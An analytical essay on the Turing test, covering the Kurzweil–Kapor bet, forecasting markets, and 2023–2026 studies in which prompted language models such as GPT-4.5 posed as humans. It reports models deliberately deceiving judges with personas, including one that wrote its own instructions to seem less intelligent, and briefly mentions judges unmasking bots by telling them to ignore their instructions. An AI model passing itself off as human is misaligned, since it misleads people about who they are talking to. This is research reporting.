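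A two-hour test still measures imitation. In a comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, a reader pointed out that people might find ways to recognise an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI might also pass an adversarial test and change little, because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers. The reader preferred forecasts of economic growth, or of how much of the economy's inputs AI supplies. Better judges and longer interviews don't answer this objection, because it applies even to a test that detects imitation perfectly.

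### Two-hour tests on Metaculus

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote the Metaculus question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which opened in July 2022. Its definitions are stricter than the bet's about who takes part:

- *Long* means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- *Informed* means that all the judges and confederates have an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
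- *Adversarial* means that the judges try their best to expose the AI, and the confederates try their best to show that they are human.

The pass mark, however, is generous. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, half the judges need to rate it above only one of them. A program could therefore pass even if the other half all correctly named it as the machine, whereas random guessing would pick it out only one time in six.

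Barnett did not fix the number of judges, so chance could still determine the result of a test with only two or three. Metaculus administrators decide whether a published test was good enough to count.

The site's question on general AI also includes a two-hour adversarial test among its requirements. Participants can send images and audio files as well as text, and judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. Judges therefore have more ways to probe than in the bet, but they don't have to be AI experts, as Barnett's question requires. In an undated comment, a Manifold user gave the question's forecast as 2030.

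### The odds

Metaculus forecasters have been confident that Kurzweil will win. On Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 of them gave an 85% chance in October 2025. Metaculus's median date for an AI passing the long, informed, adversarial test is May 2029, which implies only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. In August 2025, the middle half of that forecast ran from August 2026 to September 2033.

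Both forecasts can be reasonable. Expert judges and confederates make Barnett's test harder, although its pass mark is lower. The bet's final session is also due in 2029, while nobody has promised to hold Barnett's test.

Manifold's traders, who bet with play money, are much less sure about the bet. They gave Kurzweil a 58% chance in April 2025, and in June 2026 the main market, run by Daniel Reeves, stood at 54% with 985 traders. A smaller market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, was at 60% in July 2025. It pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, so its traders have to consider both whether the test will take place and whether a machine could pass.

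Differences in wording probably do not explain most of the gap. Manifold also had a market with the same title as the Metaculus question, which stood at 55% in November 2025, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. This suggests that the gap comes from the forecasters or their incentives. Traders may worry more about the practical obstacles, or may not want to tie up play money until 2029. Metaculus forecasters may be thinking mainly about what AI will be able to do by then.

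The market on a high-quality Turing test changed far more. Its expected year moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2046 in the spring of 2026. That figure is an average over a range that ends around 2050, so traders must have moved most of their probability to the last few years. They more likely came to doubt that anyone would run a test good enough to settle the market than became that pessimistic about AI during a year of rapid progress. One trader had asked when the tests were planned, and another answered that probably none were.

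The Long Bets page showed no result in April 2026, and by early December there was no public sign of a test session, a concession or a settlement. Kurzweil still stood by 2029 in September, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. But he now describes the goal differently, defining AGI in TWiT's *Beyond AGI* as technology that can match "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". A machine that showed a judge that much knowledge would lose him the bet.

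## What the language-model Turing tests of 2023 to 2026 show

Before the first session of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, researchers ran shorter Turing tests on language models. Judges identified the machine almost every time in some of these tests, but in another they picked it as the human over a real person in nearly three out of four games. The most successful models had instructions to play a particular kind of person, a tactic that critics had already complained about in Loebner entrants.

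### Two-party and three-party tests

In 2023 Jannai and colleagues put a two-party test online as a game called *Human or Not?*. About 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a chatbot and guessed which it was. Players recognised the chatbots 60% of the time, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026). Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen later ran a two-party test with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and its successor GPT-4o 77% of the time.

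These figures are less impressive than they look. Jones and Bergen (2026) point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that a judge in a two-party test can compare the witness only with a mental picture of how people write. The judge also doesn't know how many witnesses are machines, and may call nearly all of them human. In a three-party test, the judge can compare the machine with a real person and knows that exactly one witness is a machine, so a win rate of 50% means that judges cannot tell the two apart.

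Early language models did badly in this harder format. In one set of ten seven-minute games, judges picked out ChatGPT-4 nine times.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as a human witness. Judges wrote to a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

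All the language models received a basic prompt containing some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The persona prompt added the character of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA served as a check on whether judges were paying attention.

| System | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Both groups | 15-minute test, Prolific |
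|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups, meaning that judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa's overall result was close to even. ELIZA's low score suggests that most judges were not just guessing.

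Jones and Bergen (2025) first published their five-minute results in March 2025, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which reported the first pass of a standard three-party test. To address the concern that five minutes was too short, they later ran 396 15-minute games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which only just beat chance. It is unclear whether the extra time or the change of model explains why GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5. LLaMa is a better guide to the effect of the extra time because it took both tests. Its win rate among Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

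In the five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for breaking a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them, but few did either. Weintraub had recommended gibberish for unmasking his own program in 1991, and it may still work, though Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who tried such tactics may have been better at the game anyway.

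### Why other tests gave different results

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They put judges and witnesses in separate rooms at a New Zealand university, set no time limit and let each person play only once. The judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games.

The same team ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%, which is not statistically different from guessing. Turing proposed comparing the machine with the judges' error rate in this game, so the 50% pass mark Jones and Bergen used is probably close to his standard.

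Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other models passed because of short time limits. Their own judges took a median of 12 minutes to decide about the machine. However, they found no effect of duration on accuracy, and with only one mistake in the machine games they could hardly have detected one. The model and its prompt seem likelier to explain the difference in results. Their model, GPT-4-Turbo, is older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences, while making grammatical errors, a style that would probably seem suspicious even from a human student.

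In May 2026, a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, passed in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to struggle because its training data contains much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The judges' final verdicts were correct in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could be from about a third to two thirds, so this is weaker evidence of a pass than the 15-minute test.

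The largest project, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), used 1,916 human judges and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. In its main conversation test, judges read finished conversations without being able to ask questions, and they labelled the machines' side as AI only 47% of the time. When judges could question a human and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, they were right every time. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and the passive test included other systems, so live questioning does not explain all of the gap. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a test in which judges cannot ask questions as a Turing test.

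| Test | Model | Judges | Length | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first test | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | Students and Prolific workers | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, repeat | GPT-5, persona prompt | Prolific workers | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | University members, no computer scientists or philosophers | No limit, median 12 minutes | 97% |
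| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Volunteers from a Finnish university's database | 30 to 100 minutes, about 5 questions | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, live test | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Users of a mobile app | 1 to 20 exchanges | 100% |

### How close these tests come to a silver medal

The Finnish games lasted longest and look closest to the two-hour tests in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. But each participant acted as judge and witness at once, and the average judge asked only about five questions. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it. Segersven and Henttonen did this to keep judges from identifying the machine by the length of its answers, but it removed a clue that a Loebner judge would have had.

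Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test comes closest to the conditions for the Loebner silver medal. Judges compared the machine with a human, could ask about anything and exchanged a fair number of messages. If four such judges decided independently, a program with GPT-5's win rate would fool at least two of them about 81% of the time.

The calculation assumes that Loebner judges would have been as easy to fool as the judges in these live tests, but they might have been harder to fool. Judges in the later Loebner finals had 25 minutes, Metaculus staff expected well-informed judges, and none of the live tests recruited a panel of experts. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

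It is unclear how much expertise would help judges. Among Jones and Bergen's judges, those who said they knew more about language models did no better than the rest. But Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts for their passive language tests and found that they recognised machine answers better than other people did. The results may differ because the researchers measured expertise differently, since someone can know a bit about chatbots without working on them.

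Participants' motivation could also matter. Jones and Bergen gave the students course credit and paid the Prolific workers, and the Finnish participants entered a draw for gift cards. Neither team describes a reward for correctly identifying the machine, and Jones and Bergen suggest offering one in future tests.

A 15-minute game is still far shorter than the test in the bet, which allows two hours for each witness. The judge has to divide the 15 minutes between two witnesses, which leaves seven or eight minutes for each, about a sixteenth of the time the bet allows.

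### Are persona prompts a Loebner trick?

The models arguably won in much the same way as the Loebner entrants. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with either prompt, but its win rate doubled from 36% with the basic prompt to 73% with the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best. Hutchens had prepared similarly, by studying old transcripts to see what judges liked.

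The characters that language models are told to play also resemble those of earlier chatbots. The prompt for GPT-4's two-party test described someone young and sassy who was bad at maths and didn't know very much. Temtsin and colleagues compare this character with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose supposed age of 13 also excused weak answers.

Judges' explanations also support this criticism. In the three-party test, they cited style most often, for example that a witness "had a typo", and knowledge and reasoning far less often. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won because they made humanlike mistakes, and that this was not the sort of intelligence he thought Turing had in mind.

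Jones and Bergen nevertheless argue that a model cannot pass through superficial tricks alone, though it might fail for superficial reasons. In every game the machine competes against a real person, so to pass it must seem more human than about half the people it competes against. They also argue that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt.

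They are right that tricks alone are not enough. ELIZA consists of little else, and it won 17% of its games when judges had 15 minutes. Whalen's program, which posed as a night cleaner and won the Loebner Prize in 1994, could give real answers only about its character's own story. GPT-4.5 could stay in character on any subject the judge raised, which takes a command of language that no Loebner program had.

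But a superficial trick can still decide the contest between a fluent machine and a person. The Finnish test is the clearest example. Sixteen judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 of their verdicts on individual answers. The model was usually the one writing colloquially, so 15 of those verdicts were wrong and only 2 were correct, with the rest undecided. The judges made this mistake even though they had a human to compare with.

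ChatGPT 5.2 had written its own persona prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed a young Finn who forgets details, is sometimes evasive and aims "not to appear intelligent or helpful". Bergen had remarked that models could seem human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 could evidently do both when asked.

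### Whether Goodhart's law applies

The test was a poor measure of intelligence even before anyone optimized for it. GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, although the two are clearly not equally intelligent. Goodhart's law describes measures that become unreliable once people optimize for them, so it fits neither this test nor the Loebner ranking well.

The law has more force if the test is supposed to measure how human a machine seems. An exact copy of the average person would win half its games, so GPT-4.5's 73% needs explaining. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AI systems behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that people also differ in how well they fit it. Some humans would regularly beat others, so a machine that wins more than half its games may still be humanlike.

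They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If so, GPT-4.5 outscored them by catering to the judges' expectations. That would be a small example of Goodhart's law, produced by a single prompt. A company could probably increase the effect by training a model specifically to win such games.

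### What the test measures now

Bergen concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". In 1950, reasoning was one of the hardest things for a machine to imitate, so questions about chess or arithmetic were a sensible way to expose one. Machines now do these things well, and judges look for personality, humour and ignorance instead. Bergen's conclusion fits how the judges behaved, and it explains how the test could have become harder in one respect while machines became more capable.

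*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary reposted by Conffab, argues that machines can apparently show the flexible, general competence of human thought, and cites the Turing-test result of March 2025 as a leading piece of evidence. Five minutes of mostly small talk cannot support that conclusion, even if it is true.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) thinks that whether a model passes the Turing test depends on who is judging. He borrows a distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" from Dennett, who once chaired the Loebner committee. Models already pass with credulous judges, such as ordinary people who chat with a model and notice nothing odd, but Rapaport holds that they still fail with incredulous judges, such as experts who look for missing abilities.

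The distinction is useful for describing how Jones and Bergen's judges differed from the ones Metaculus staff had in mind. But Rapaport defines aggressive probing as a case in which the judge can tell the difference, so the machine fails by definition. His incredulous judge also compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, a standard many real people would not meet. Some of the abilities on his list, such as making plans and acting without a prompt, have little to do with passing for an ordinary person, and he concedes that models may already have some of them.

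Rapaport argues that how a machine passes doesn't matter, because judges see only its output and nobody checks a person's neurons before calling them intelligent. On this view, people who object to tricks are really objecting to lenient judges. A trick that fooled a determined expert for hours would be hard to distinguish from the ability it imitates. That seems right for very long tests, but it does not answer the objection to the five-minute results.

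In a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed replacing the imitation game with a test of work, the "Turing-AGI Test". A judge sets a job that lasts several days, and the machine or a skilled human does it on a computer with a web browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human, according to Blockchain News' *Andrew Ng Proposes Turing-AGI Test in 2026* (2026). Developers don't know the job in advance, so they cannot easily prepare for it, and the machine gains nothing by faking typing errors.

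Ng supports the proposal by claiming that the Loebner Prize found that a program had to simulate human typing errors to fool judges, perhaps even more than it had to show intelligence. This overstates the evidence. Hutchens did program HeX to fake typing errors, but the contest ranked whole programs and never compared the same program with and without errors, so it could not show that the errors were necessary. Ng's broader point, that entrants could do well without showing intelligence, is sound.

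### Capable systems that fail

The Turing test can also make a very capable system look weak. The clearest example is GPT-4o, which judges chose as the human only 21% of the time. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was so unhelpful, and one did not think an AI would be so rude. Judges who cited a witness's ignorance as a reason to think it was human were right more often than most, so a model that answers every question correctly is at a disadvantage.

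Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons why GPT-3.5-Turbo never fooled anyone in their live test. It could discuss chemistry and physics at a level that would baffle most people, and it might say it was an AI when a question was personal or unsafe. In a follow-up with a LLaMa model whose safeguards they had switched off, judges made some mistakes. That model was also newer, so the safeguards may not explain all of the difference.

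The same team compared how well image-captioning programs described pictures with how well they passed for human. A program called GIT scored higher than another called BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP imitated humans better. Across the tasks, how well programs imitated humans was almost unrelated to how well they did on ordinary measures of performance.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the Turing test on similar grounds in 1995. They thought it was a harmful goal for computing because a successful program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble", as *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recalls. They wanted computers to amplify human abilities instead of mimicking them.

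A recent result in mathematics shows how far apart the two goals have moved. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and whether its author seemed human didn't matter to them. To pass a Turing test, the same model would have to hide its ability to produce such a proof.
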